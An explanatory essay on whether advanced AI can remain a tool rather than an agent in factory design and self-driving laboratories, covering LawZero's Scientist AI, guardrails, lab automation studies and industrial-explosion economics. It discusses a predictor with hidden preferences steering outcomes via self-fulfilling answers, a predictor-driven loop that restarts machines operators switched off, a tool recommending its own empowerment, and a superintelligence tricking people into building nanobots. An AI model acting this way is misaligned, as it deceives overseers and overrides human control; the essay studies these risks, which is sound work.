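- The chemical plant will extract enough aluminium: 95%.
- If it does, the wire machines will make enough wire: 90%.
- If both happen, the assembly robots will finish the copy within a year: 60%.

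Multiplying the three gives a 51% chance of success, and assembly is the weakest part. The generator might then propose a second assembly robot. If this raises the assembly figure to 85%, the overall chance rises to 73%. The engineer can repeat this until the design is good enough to build, or until the remaining uncertainty is about something that nobody has measured.

The procedure becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows, because a search for high scores also finds the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose only 100 of a million designs would work. The Predictor gives high scores to all 100, but also to one in a thousand of the designs that would fail. About 1,100 designs then have high scores, and only 9% of them work. Bengio and colleagues call such mistakes "false treasures" when they arise from an overconfident world model. Averaging over theories should reduce them, since a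 design then has to score well under several theories, but it doesn't help if every theory leaves out the same fact about lunar dust.

Bengio and colleagues also accept that asking for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of agents, the problem Yudkowsky raised about searching for plans. Their main protection is a guardrail that estimates the harm an answer might cause before the system releases it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the system would return no prediction.

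For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues would also forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. Users who wanted a factory design could then not take the obvious shortcut of asking what a brilliant engineer would build. They also could not ask whether operators will ignore a noisy alarm, so a factory's designers would need either fuller access or another source of advice about people.

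### What LawZero has built so far

Scientist AI is still mostly a theory. In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Their central result is

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible Predictors that fit the training target equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

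They expect R to be tiny because causing a major disaster would take many false answers that all fit together, and few Predictors would make such a pattern of errors by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number for a working system. The result also leaves out honest mistakes, which matter greatly to anyone who builds a chemical plant from the answers. The step that separates facts from claims has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

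Nvidia donated computing resources that month to train and test the main components on a larger scale (LawZero, 2026). By late November LawZero had published theoretical work and an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to check the actions of other companies' AI systems. A team member told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that a completely new model would come "maybe at the end". It will therefore be some time before anyone can test whether a Scientist AI could help design a motor, let alone a factory.

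### Can an answer be an action?

Even a system that only answers questions affects the world when people act on its answers. Suppose a factory's managers will keep buying from a chip supplier only if the Predictor gives the supplier at least a 50% chance of surviving the year. If the Predictor answers 90%, they keep buying, and the supplier's chance is 90%. If it answers 10%, they leave, and the chance falls to 10%. Both answers are correct, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the Predictor gives. A system with a hidden preference could choose the future it preferred without saying anything false.

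During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask what the probability would be if the system's answer were 90%, 10%, or some other number. Each of these questions has one correct answer, so the Predictor has no choice of answers to exploit. If several predictions would each come true once made, a fixed rule outside the Predictor can choose among them, for example by taking the least committal one about the future. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

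### Putting the Predictor in a loop

Creating an agent on purpose would be much simpler. Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that a short master program could turn a tool into an agent, and Bengio and colleagues said the same of Scientist AI in 2025. Someone could repeatedly ask the system which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action and include the results in the next question.

Imagine a program like this running a factory with a target of 10,000 motors by the end of the year. Every hour it lists some possible actions, asks the Predictor about each and carries out the one most likely to meet the target. One hour the answers are:

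| Action | Chance of meeting the target | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a worn press | 90% | 0.1% |
| Run the other presses faster | 93% | 0.4% |
| Restart machines that operators have switched off | 97% | 6% |

The program restarts the machines. The Predictor has no goal and has answered every question honestly, but it and the program together are an agent, because they pursue the target without anyone approving each step. If the Predictor were good enough, that agent would be general. The objection is correct, and Bengio and colleagues accept it.

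A guardrail could help here too. If the program had to reject any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, it would run the other presses faster instead. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent proposes a software patch and the Predictor forecasts what installing it would do. But the guardrail can only block harms its designers included, and the 2026 safety argument does not cover agents people build on top of the Predictor.

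This kind of agent does have some advantages over one that acquired its goals in training. Its goal is a line in a program that an engineer can read and change. The Predictor has no reason to protect the program from shutdown, although the program may still select an action that prevents it.

The loop is also more dangerous in some factories than in others. The predictive controllers in chemical plants run such a loop, but their models cover little more than temperatures, pressures and flows, and they can only adjust valves and heaters. Engineers could similarly limit the actions of a loop with a general Predictor by letting it choose only among a few machine speeds. It could not then restart a machine that an operator had switched off, even if doing so would be useful. Engineers would lose this protection if they let the system propose its own actions.

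Design doesn't need the loop, because an engineer can take a week to consider the Predictor's answers and decide what to change, and no machine has to act in the meantime. Production needs decisions every second, but narrow controllers can make most of them. If Scientist AI works as its designers hope, a company could use it to design a factory and install narrow controllers to run the factory, without ever connecting Scientist AI to the controllers.

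## Experiments that a new process needs

A factory design may depend on facts that nobody has measured, such as how hot a surface must be for a new coating to form properly. Finding these facts takes experiments, not a search through more designs. With Karnofsky's tool, people would still have to run the experiments, which becomes harder when a process needs thousands of them, each chosen based on the result of the last.

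### Can reasoning replace the laboratory?

The sharpest disagreement about how many experiments are necessary concerns self-replicating nanobots. In 2008 Yudkowsky described how a superintelligent AI with only an internet connection might build molecular machines. It would work out which proteins fit together into a simple machine, email the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, and pay someone to mix the vials the laboratories send, or trick them into doing it. This machine would accept instructions, perhaps as sound waves, and build better machines.

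*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that developing nanobots would take long laboratory work. An engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already measured how each chip behaves, but nobody has measured the parts of a new kind of nanobot. Physicists know the laws that govern those parts, but no computer can solve the equations exactly for a large system, so they use approximations that have to be checked against experiments. The AI would therefore need good laboratories where it could have prototypes built and learn how they failed. It couldn't easily disguise this work, since unrelated experiments would reveal little about nanomachines. The essay concludes that operators could probably delay nanobots by years if they wanted to.

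One reply compared this argument to doubts about protein folding. In 2008 some people thought that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, but the narrow AI system AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict this for natural proteins. Designing a few proteins that fold in especially predictable ways should be easier. Another commenter argued that people depend on constant experiments because their reasoning contains so many errors. An AI that made fewer errors could get more out of existing data, choose designs that tolerate small mistakes in its simulations, and try several plans in parallel. This commenter wouldn't bet either way, at even odds, on whether a superintelligence could produce nanobots without first running its own experiments.

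AlphaFold is good evidence that finding patterns can replace calculations that look hopeless. But it learned from a large database of experimentally determined protein structures, and nobody has a similar database for nanomachines.

Small differences in accuracy can also greatly change the chance that a machine works. Suppose a machine has 200 kinds of contact between its parts and works only if the AI has predicted all of them correctly. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the machine has a 13% chance of working the first time. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%. Better reasoning could therefore save many trials, but without testing some of the contacts, the AI would have trouble telling whether its accuracy was 99% or 99.9%.

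### Placing carbon atoms

Experiments in mechanosynthesis provide some evidence about how much can be learned by calculation. Mechanosynthesis means making chemical bonds by moving molecules into position, and a nanofactory would depend on it. In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle helped start the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to build with diamond and similar materials. Almost all its work was theoretical. In one of its simulations, a tool with germanium atoms near its tip tried to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time.

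Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began experiments in 2008. After ten months on diamond, the group had only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. It later switched to silicon, partly because a damaged microscope tip is easier to repair there. On silicon, researchers can repair the tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so they have to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The simulations of carbon placement did not cover this problem.

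The field then published little for years, partly because some researchers were filing patents instead of writing journal papers, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a researcher at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors of the company's recent papers. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, introduced its method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The inverted version moves a flat silicon chip over scattered molecules that stand upright and serve as the tips. Each molecule also carries a pair of carbon atoms, which the researchers transfer to the chip as follows:

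1. They use one of the molecules to take an image of the chip and choose a site.
2. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's surface, leaving two reactive spots.
3. A higher voltage removes the iodine atom that caps the molecule's carbon pair.
4. With the voltage off, they push the chip towards the molecule and pull it back. They go 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time and take a new image after each attempt.
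5. When the image changes, they move to a fresh molecule and use it to check what is on the chip.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) built carbon structures on silicon at four degrees above absolute zero. They placed a first carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93%) and a second pair beside it in 71 of 73 (97%). They then extended one pair into a chain of four atoms in 45 of 49 attempts (92%) and the other in 27 of 32 (84%). At these rates, all four steps would succeed in a row about 70% of the time. The largest pattern they built was an X of 18 carbon atoms. Overall, about 7 attempts in 100 failed, whereas Drexler assumes one error in a trillion for his nanofactory design.

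The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, report that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers had calculated the energy needed to break each of two competing bonds, but the results, 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, were too close for them to predict which would break. They then designed a tool to remove silicon, replacing the germanium atom with carbon to strengthen one of the bonds and shortening the molecule's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

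This result partly supports each side of the nanobot dispute. Calculation could not predict what the original tool would do, but it helped the researchers find a much better one without testing hundreds of alternatives. Proving that a tool is reliable, however, takes many trials. A run of 163 successes is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in a trillion would take about three trillion attempts without a failure. An arm working at the speed Drexler proposed, a million atoms per second, could make that many attempts in 35 days, but today's microscopes are far slower. Researchers also still have to progress from making patterns on silicon to building working machine parts.

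### More trials and more chances to check

If a new process needed only five trials, people could easily run them on an AI's advice, so the AI could remain a tool. But people would have few chances to notice a problem. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the person mixing the vials performs one simple action and may learn its purpose only when it is too late.

Running 10,000 trials for a new process requires equipment, materials and staff, and people can inspect the results along the way. But spending five minutes checking each trial would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, so people would be strongly tempted to let the AI proceed alone. Approving trials in batches of 100 would cut this to about eight hours if each batch took five minutes to check. The AI would then have to either plan all 100 trials in a batch before seeing any of their results, or change some of them without approval.

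Needing more experiments makes a dangerous project slower and more visible, but it also makes tool AI less convenient. The essay on nanobots acknowledges that automated factories and better robots could weaken its argument. Laboratories that automatically select and run experiments could also weaken it.

### A laboratory with a fixed menu

In a self-driving laboratory, machines carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle as representing what is known, selecting an experiment and running it. The software often selects experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which weighs how good a result is likely to be against how uncertain it is.

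Suppose a laboratory wants well-ordered films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The only setting it can change is the temperature of the surface on which the film grows, from 200 to 750 °C in steps of 10. An X-ray measurement gives each film a score, and a higher score means a better-ordered crystal. The laboratory repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model. From the films made so far, the software predicts a score μ for each untried temperature, with an uncertainty σ.
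2. Score the candidates. It calculates how much each temperature can be expected to improve on f*, the best score so far.
3. Run the best one. The machines grow a film at the temperature with the highest expected improvement and measure it.
4. Update. The software adds the result to its data and fits the model again.

A film that scores y improves on the record by y − f* if it beats it, and by zero otherwise. If the model's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the average improvement is

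EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. Suppose the best film so far scored 36, and the model makes these predictions:

| Temperature | Predicted score (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 °C | 1 | 5 | almost 0 |
| 650 °C | 26 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 710 °C | 37 | 2 | 1.4 |

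The software chooses 650 °C, even though it predicts a worse film there than at 710 °C, because the prediction for 650 °C is so uncertain that the film could turn out much better. Suppose the film made at 650 °C scores 55. The expected improvement at 710 °C then falls to almost zero. If the updated model predicts 54 for 670 °C, with an uncertainty of 6, the expected improvement there is 1.9, and 670 °C may be the next choice.

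Like the predictive controllers in chemical plants, this laboratory is a narrow agent. It can only choose among 56 temperatures, and an engineer can check all of them for safety in advance. It can't extend the growing time, buy another instrument or evaluate whether the X-ray score measures the right thing. If a technician read the software's recommendation and set the temperature by hand, the same software would be a tool rather than an agent.

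Chemists can use this kind of system for real work. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) cites RoboChem-Flex, a modular laboratory that uses Bayesian optimisation to improve chemical reactions, either alone or with a person in the loop. The paper argues that a language model should be judged by whether it improves on a strong automated laboratory that doesn't have one.

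### Laboratories run by language models

Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, came close to such a comparison. They gave the lithium cobalt oxide task to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents used the same equipment as the earlier Bayesian optimisation and chose from the same 56 temperatures. They grew and measured 18 films without human intervention, alternating between temperatures they expected to work and ones they expected to fail, and wrote down a prediction each time.

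Of the 18 predictions, 15 were right, but the agents learned the most from the three that were wrong. They started at 600 °C, which they expected to be nearly ideal, and the film scored 0.001. They then predicted that 700 °C would fail, but that film scored 35.6. On the tenth run, they predicted a score of 0.2 at 650 °C, and the film scored 54.9. The best film, made at 670 °C, scored 61.6. Even for a well-studied material, the model's prior knowledge was wrong enough to ruin the first film, though a few experiments were enough to correct it.

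Bayesian optimisation had also found the best temperature, but the language model described in writing which temperatures work and gave possible reasons. Takahara and colleagues did not compare the two methods with equal numbers of runs, and they tried each temperature only once, so the small differences among the best films may be due to chance.

The agents in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) had many more options to choose from. They searched combinations of 19 metals for solid materials that conduct lithium ions. One agent looked for abnormal results and proposed experiments to explain them, while others looked for patterns and applied them to new mixtures. For example, when a compound containing manganese and scandium conducted poorly in an early test, the first agent suggested that the ingredients might not have fully reacted, and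 raised the furnace temperature from 450 °C to 500 °C and then 550 °C. A slightly different mixture of the same elements eventually conducted about three times as well as the original compound.

The agents had one success in their first 75 samples (1.33%) and four in their last 75 (5.33%). If five successes fell at random among the 150 samples, at least four would land in the last 75 about 18% of the time. The campaign is therefore better evidence that agents can keep a laboratory busy with sensible experiments than that they get better at choosing them.

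It also shows how physical work limits the value of fast thinking. A heating cycle took 21 hours on average, and the two furnaces held six samples each. Even with the furnaces always full, heating all 352 samples would have taken about 26 days. At five minutes each, a person could have approved all 263 samples that the agents chose in 22 hours, spread over the 53-day campaign, so the AI could have remained a tool with little delay.

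Some decisions must be made very quickly, such as how to correct a robot's grip while it inserts a plate. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that their language-model agent was too slow to make them. Their system, which uses GPT-6 Astra, builds a simulated copy of a laboratory and works out how to operate the equipment, first in simulation and then by trial and error on the real robots. Once a procedure works, the agent writes it as a script with sensor checks and recovery steps. The script then runs without the language model, which takes over only if something happens that the script doesn't cover. As with AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, finding the procedure takes far more intelligence than running it.

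In one demonstration, the system wrote and ran 236 liquid-handling commands and 19 robot stages to make light-emitting nanocrystals in a 96-well plate. In another, it took over an existing RoboChem-Flex platform and carried out ten photochemical runs. These demonstrations are mainly evidence about setting up and running experiments, since neither was a long search for a better material.

| Laboratory | Experiments | Who chose them | What people still did |
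|---|---|---|---|
| Takahara and colleagues | 18 films | Agents, from 56 temperatures | Set the goal, the menu and the number of runs |
| Fei and colleagues | 352 samples in 53 days | Agents chose 263, people 89 | Sealed samples for X-ray measurement and helped with other tests |
| Bai and colleagues | One 96-well plate and ten photochemical runs | The system planned them to meet people's goals | Prepared chemicals, approved plans and supervised |

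People also had to step in when things went wrong. Bai and colleagues report that some devices failed without sending an error message, so the agent couldn't detect the failure. Agents sometimes disagreed and kept repeating the same argument until a person settled it. An operator had to help set a needle's depth because the cameras couldn't show how far down it should go.

Mistakes matter more here than in a chat because a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out. Bai and colleagues therefore limit the robots' speed, stop them automatically if they make unexpected contact, and give operators a separate stop control. They warn against relying on the model to refuse unsafe instructions, because GPT-6 Astra and other models have followed such instructions in tests with real robots.

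### Where the menu runs out

A fixed menu of experiments isn't enough when an experiment needs equipment that the laboratory doesn't have. The agents in Fei and colleagues' laboratory often explained differences in conductivity by how the metal atoms were arranged in the crystal, but the laboratory had no instrument to check this. Testing more temperatures or mixtures wouldn't have settled the question. Someone had to recognise what kind of measurement was missing and decide whether it was worth the cost.

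AI can now fill some of these gaps. When a stirring device had no holder to keep vials in place, Bai and colleagues' system designed and printed one. A robot arm then lifted the holder off the printer, lined it up using a camera and pressed it into an empty slot. This goes beyond choosing from a fixed list of options, but a plastic holder is far simpler than a new scientific instrument, and people had supplied the printer, the robot and a device with a slot for the holder.

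An experiment can also produce a surprising result that nobody planned to measure. An optimiser that receives only the X-ray score can't distinguish between two failed films that both score near zero. In Takahara and colleagues' experiment, the agent noticed bright particles in a microscope image of the first film and wrote a program to measure them. Films grown at 250–320 °C had almost none, while particles covered 4–6% of the surface of films grown at 400–630 °C, although the X-ray scores were all close to zero. The agent suggested that the films had failed for different reasons. Nobody had told it to look for particles, so this took some general ability. But the agent didn't need to control the furnace, since a system that only read the images could have pointed out the particles to a researcher.

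Changing the aim is harder to delegate. Fei and colleagues told their agents to prefer materials with the spinel crystal structure. One of the best conductors also contained other crystals, which probably accounted for much of its conductivity. As instructed, the agents kept trying to remove these crystals, but they never did so without losing the high conductivity. A researcher might have decided that a good conductor mattered more than a pure spinel. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes BOARS, a system that keeps a person in the loop because targets set in advance can be too rigid. Because each heating cycle takes 21 hours, a researcher could reconsider the target after every batch without holding up the furnaces.

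## Why people may use agents where none is required

A company that could run its factory with narrow controllers may still choose a general agent because the agent costs less, works faster or is what suppliers sell. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects most users to make this choice, arguing that agents will get more done than tools and become more intelligent. Karnofsky had expected tool AI to be the normal form of advanced AI.

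### Faster decisions

The claim that agents get more done rests partly on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits how much speeding up the other steps can help. As software gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time, so a company gains more by letting the software act alone. Suppose a machine breaks down, scheduling software takes five minutes to work out a new plan, and a manager takes five minutes to approve it. Faster software can at most halve the total time. Once the software needs only one second, the manager accounts for nearly all of the delay, and skipping the approval makes the response about 300 times as fast.

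Gwern adds that people may stop contributing anything useful. In chess contests between teams made up of both humans and programs, the humans at first improved the programs' play. By about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. Human intervention could likewise make an automated factory run worse.

But Amdahl's law also implies that agents save little time where a process has to wait for metal to cool or a coating to cure, as the lithium laboratory waited for its furnaces. People can check each decision during those waits with almost no delay. Agents also add little where decisions come every second, because narrow controllers already make most of them. Gwern's argument applies best to decisions that are too varied for a fixed rule and too urgent to wait for a person, such as what to do when a spill blocks the main conveyor.

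Demand, as well as speed, may lead people to use agents. Gwern notes that people who ask Google Maps for a route want to arrive and would rather not drive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It also argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more agent-like, whatever the engineers intend. A manufacturer may then end up with a general agent because mass production makes it cheaper than a specialized one, which is also why a toaster may contain a general-purpose chip.

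### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern thinks agents will become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a robot arm could learn from a recording of random movements. If a successful grip takes ten correct movements in a row, and each random movement has a one in ten chance of being correct, only one sequence in ten billion succeeds, so the recording will almost certainly contain no successful grip. An arm that tries its best sequence, measures how close it came and adjusts will succeed much sooner.

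Choosing each test in light of earlier results also saves effort on easier problems. Suppose a glue fails above some temperature, and an engineer wants to know which of 1,000 possible settings is the highest safe one. Testing every setting takes 1,000 trials, but a system that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten. Gwern extends the point to computation, where a program can choose which parts of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a problem and which settings to use in its own training.

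Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because the agent could choose not to act and would then be a tool. As he notes, this assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. A factory owner would want evidence of that before connecting the agent to a furnace, and gathering such evidence costs money.

Most of these choices don't require an agent in the finished factory. A program that decides which part of an image to examine does nothing to the outside world. A robot arm can practise in a test cell, and the company can then copy the trained policy into a thousand arms and switch off the learning.

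The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes how much agency contributes to intelligence. In Barak's view, most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of data, and turning the predictor into a useful assistant takes little extra training. Barak put the predictor's share of the computing for GPT-3.5 at 99.9%, but that figure is out of date because developers have since devoted much more computing to learning by trial and error. Barak also expects people to build agents. But if one large predictor can support many products, a manufacturer could use it both in an inspection program that only reports faults and in an agent that repairs them.

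### When the best plan is to employ the planner

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong described another route from tools to agents in *Tools want to become agents*. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. The tool can recommend this without wanting anything, as long as its search includes the option and scores it highly.

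Suppose a company asks a planning tool how to run a Moon factory for ten years, and the tool compares three plans:

| Plan | Cost | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts of operators on Earth | $900 million | 80% of capacity |
| Narrow controllers and a small repair team | $300 million | 92% |
| Connect the planning tool to the machines | $100 million | 97% |

A search that counts only cost and output will recommend the last plan. Armstrong adds that the recommendation might be less obvious. A complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead managers to consult the tool so often that it effectively runs the factory.

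One commenter objected that people could give the tool a bounded task, such as doing one thing and then stopping. Another replied that even a tool that stops after suggesting a plan could suggest one that turns it into an agent. A better objection is that many tools cannot generate such a plan. A motor design program, for example, varies wire and steel and cannot propose using itself as an agent. Only a tool that plans whole operations and can predict what it would do if put in charge could find Armstrong's plan.

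Even then, a person has to accept the plan. If it is the best one, a human consultant might recommend it too, and the argument becomes an economic one like Gwern's. If it looks best only because the search left out the risk of an accident, the managers can add that risk and run the search again.

### How many factories people can supervise

A shortage of supervisors could also push a growing industry towards autonomy. Suppose each factory needs a tenth of a supervisor and there are 10,000 supervisors. The largest possible number of factories is

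N = S / s = 10,000 / 0.1 = 100,000

where S is the number of supervisors and s is the number each factory needs. If a single factory and its descendants double every year, there are 65,536 factories after sixteen years, and they reach the limit during the seventeenth. A fixed annual delivery of chips would slow growth to a straight line, but a fixed number of supervisors stops it altogether, because existing factories need supervision every year.

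The limit depends on what takes up the supervisors' time. A production line whose local rules fix nine faults in ten might still stop about 315 times a year. If a person spends 38 minutes on each stop, that comes to 200 hours, or a tenth of a 2,000-hour working year. The company could reduce this in several ways:

| Change | Supervision per factory each year | Largest number of factories |
|---|---|---|
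| None | 200 hours | 100,000 |
| Local rules fix 99 faults in 100 | 20 hours | 1 million |
| A general agent handles nine stops in ten alone | 20 hours | 1 million |
| A tool diagnoses every stop, and a person approves the repair in two minutes | 10.5 hours | 1.9 million |

Narrow automation can therefore raise the limit as much as an agent can, and ordinary machinery has long reduced the number of workers a plant needs. As an illustration, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, compares a steel mill that employs fifty workers in 1947 with one that employs five in 2017 in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026). But a tenfold reduction in seventy years means halving the need for workers every 21 years. If the number of factories doubled every year, the number of workers each one needs would have to halve every year, and a single tenfold reduction allows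 only 3.3 more doublings.

A general system has an advantage with unforeseen faults, even if it only gives advice. If approving repairs took too long, supervisors could approve each type of repair once, or inspect a random sample of factories. A sample of 1,000 is about as accurate for a hundred million factories as for a million. The machines would act without approval between inspections, but they don't have to be general agents to follow approved procedures.

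Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects limits like this to matter little. If people still have to do one task in twenty, workers who used to do the other nineteen can move to that one, so output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. That takes about 4.3 years at one doubling a year, and Binder thinks engineers will probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then. If they haven't, those tasks could still limit output. In a growth model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

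### Tool World and Agent World

In a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimated how much an economy might gain from agents between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents also replace workers and researchers, and can multiply. Output in Agent World is

Y = K^0.35 × [A(L + ωM)]^0.65

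where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, M is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people's work each agent does. Tool World has the same equation without ωM. Doubling the effective workforce with agents raises output by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57%, if machines and technology stay the same.

Many of the model's inputs are guesses, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as 1 to 10 for ω. Growth averaged 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs with very high growth raised Agent World's average, and its median growth was 4.6%. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could support. In about 2% of runs, where agents were inefficient and short of computing,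 Tool World grew faster.

Agent World's lead follows largely from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. Sytsma assumes that the size of the human population limits Tool World, and that people in Agent World have already made agents safe. Tool World also leaves out the kind of automation that factories use most, such as welding robots, which replace workers but aren't general agents. The comparison therefore estimates the value of replacing labour, but not how much of that value depends on generality or agency.

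Sytsma also calculated that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its slower growth. The exact figure depends on how much people dislike risk. Sytsma notes that this threshold could be easy to meet if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe.

### How fast could robots build robots?

Studies of an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories and more robots, predict much faster growth. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar analysed the idea in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, divides the explosion into three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then machines replicate on their own, and finally factories build with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case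 for output doubling every week. The first phase could use tool AI, because people carry out the AI's instructions.

Binder's 2026 series uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. Von Neumann also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. For a single industry, the rate is

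g = (1 − a − d) / k

where a is the share of output that goes into materials, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the amount of equipment needed to produce one unit of output a year. If a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and k = 0.6, then g is about 0.67 per year, and output doubles in about a year. The full calculation does this for all the industries together.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a doubling time at maximum growth of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how intensively factories use their equipment. With moderate consumption, this rises to 1.2 to 2.2 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* reduces the maximum-growth figure to four to eight months by using production methods better suited to robots. Sytsma's Agent World takes about twelve years to double at its average growth rate, partly because it invests only 20–30% of its output. Today's economy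 could not reach Binder's rates immediately because, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains, it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal.

Binder assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, including operating robots. In the calculation, however, intelligence appears only as the cost of robots and computing. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, output doubles in just over two years. Binder uses humanoid robots to keep the estimate cautious, and notes that a self-driving vehicle would automate deliveries better than a humanoid driver. Narrow machines would produce the same growth if together they did all the work at the same cost, but the calculation doesn't address whether they could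 do all of it.

Binder's figures suggest one economic reason to prefer versatile robots. Narrow automation can reduce the need for supervisors, but it can also slow replication because the added machinery must be copied too. The 2017 steel mill needs far more labour-saving machinery than the 1947 mill. The fastest growth the US economy could achieve with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because production now takes more equipment. If versatile robots were cheap, a growing industry could build the simpler 1947 mill and staff it with robots.

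*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly humanoid robot production could grow with ordinary human managers and workers running the factories. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand soared at the end of 2027, the paper estimates that production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take at least six to nine months to build, and the present supply of precision gears is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making ten million a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, not counting those at suppliers, so a shortage of people to run these factories would be unlikely to stop the early growth.

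### Keeping the slow decisions

Drexler expects competition to give AI control over some decisions but not others. In missile defence or high-speed trading, anyone who waits for human approval may lose. Strategic decisions take effect more slowly, so people have time to consider them. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people several excellent options. A strategy that people have approved can include fast responses, as when the United States developed its nuclear strategy over decades but allowed for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because handing over more of it would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

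Adjusting a cutting tool in a factory is a tactical decision, while building a second factory is a strategic one. Suppose people take a week to make the strategic decision for each new generation of factories. After ten years, a rival that skips the week will be about 14% larger if construction takes a year, and about three times as large if it takes four months. Drexler's argument is therefore strong at the growth rates in Binder's first estimate but weaker at those in the later one. People could avoid the delay by deciding on the next generation while the current one is being built, or by approving several generations in advance.

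Binder and Moorhouse's *How fast is post-AGI growth* discusses why competition also makes restraint hard to sustain. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. This pressures countries to replace labour quickly, but people in both countries could still decide what the machines make.

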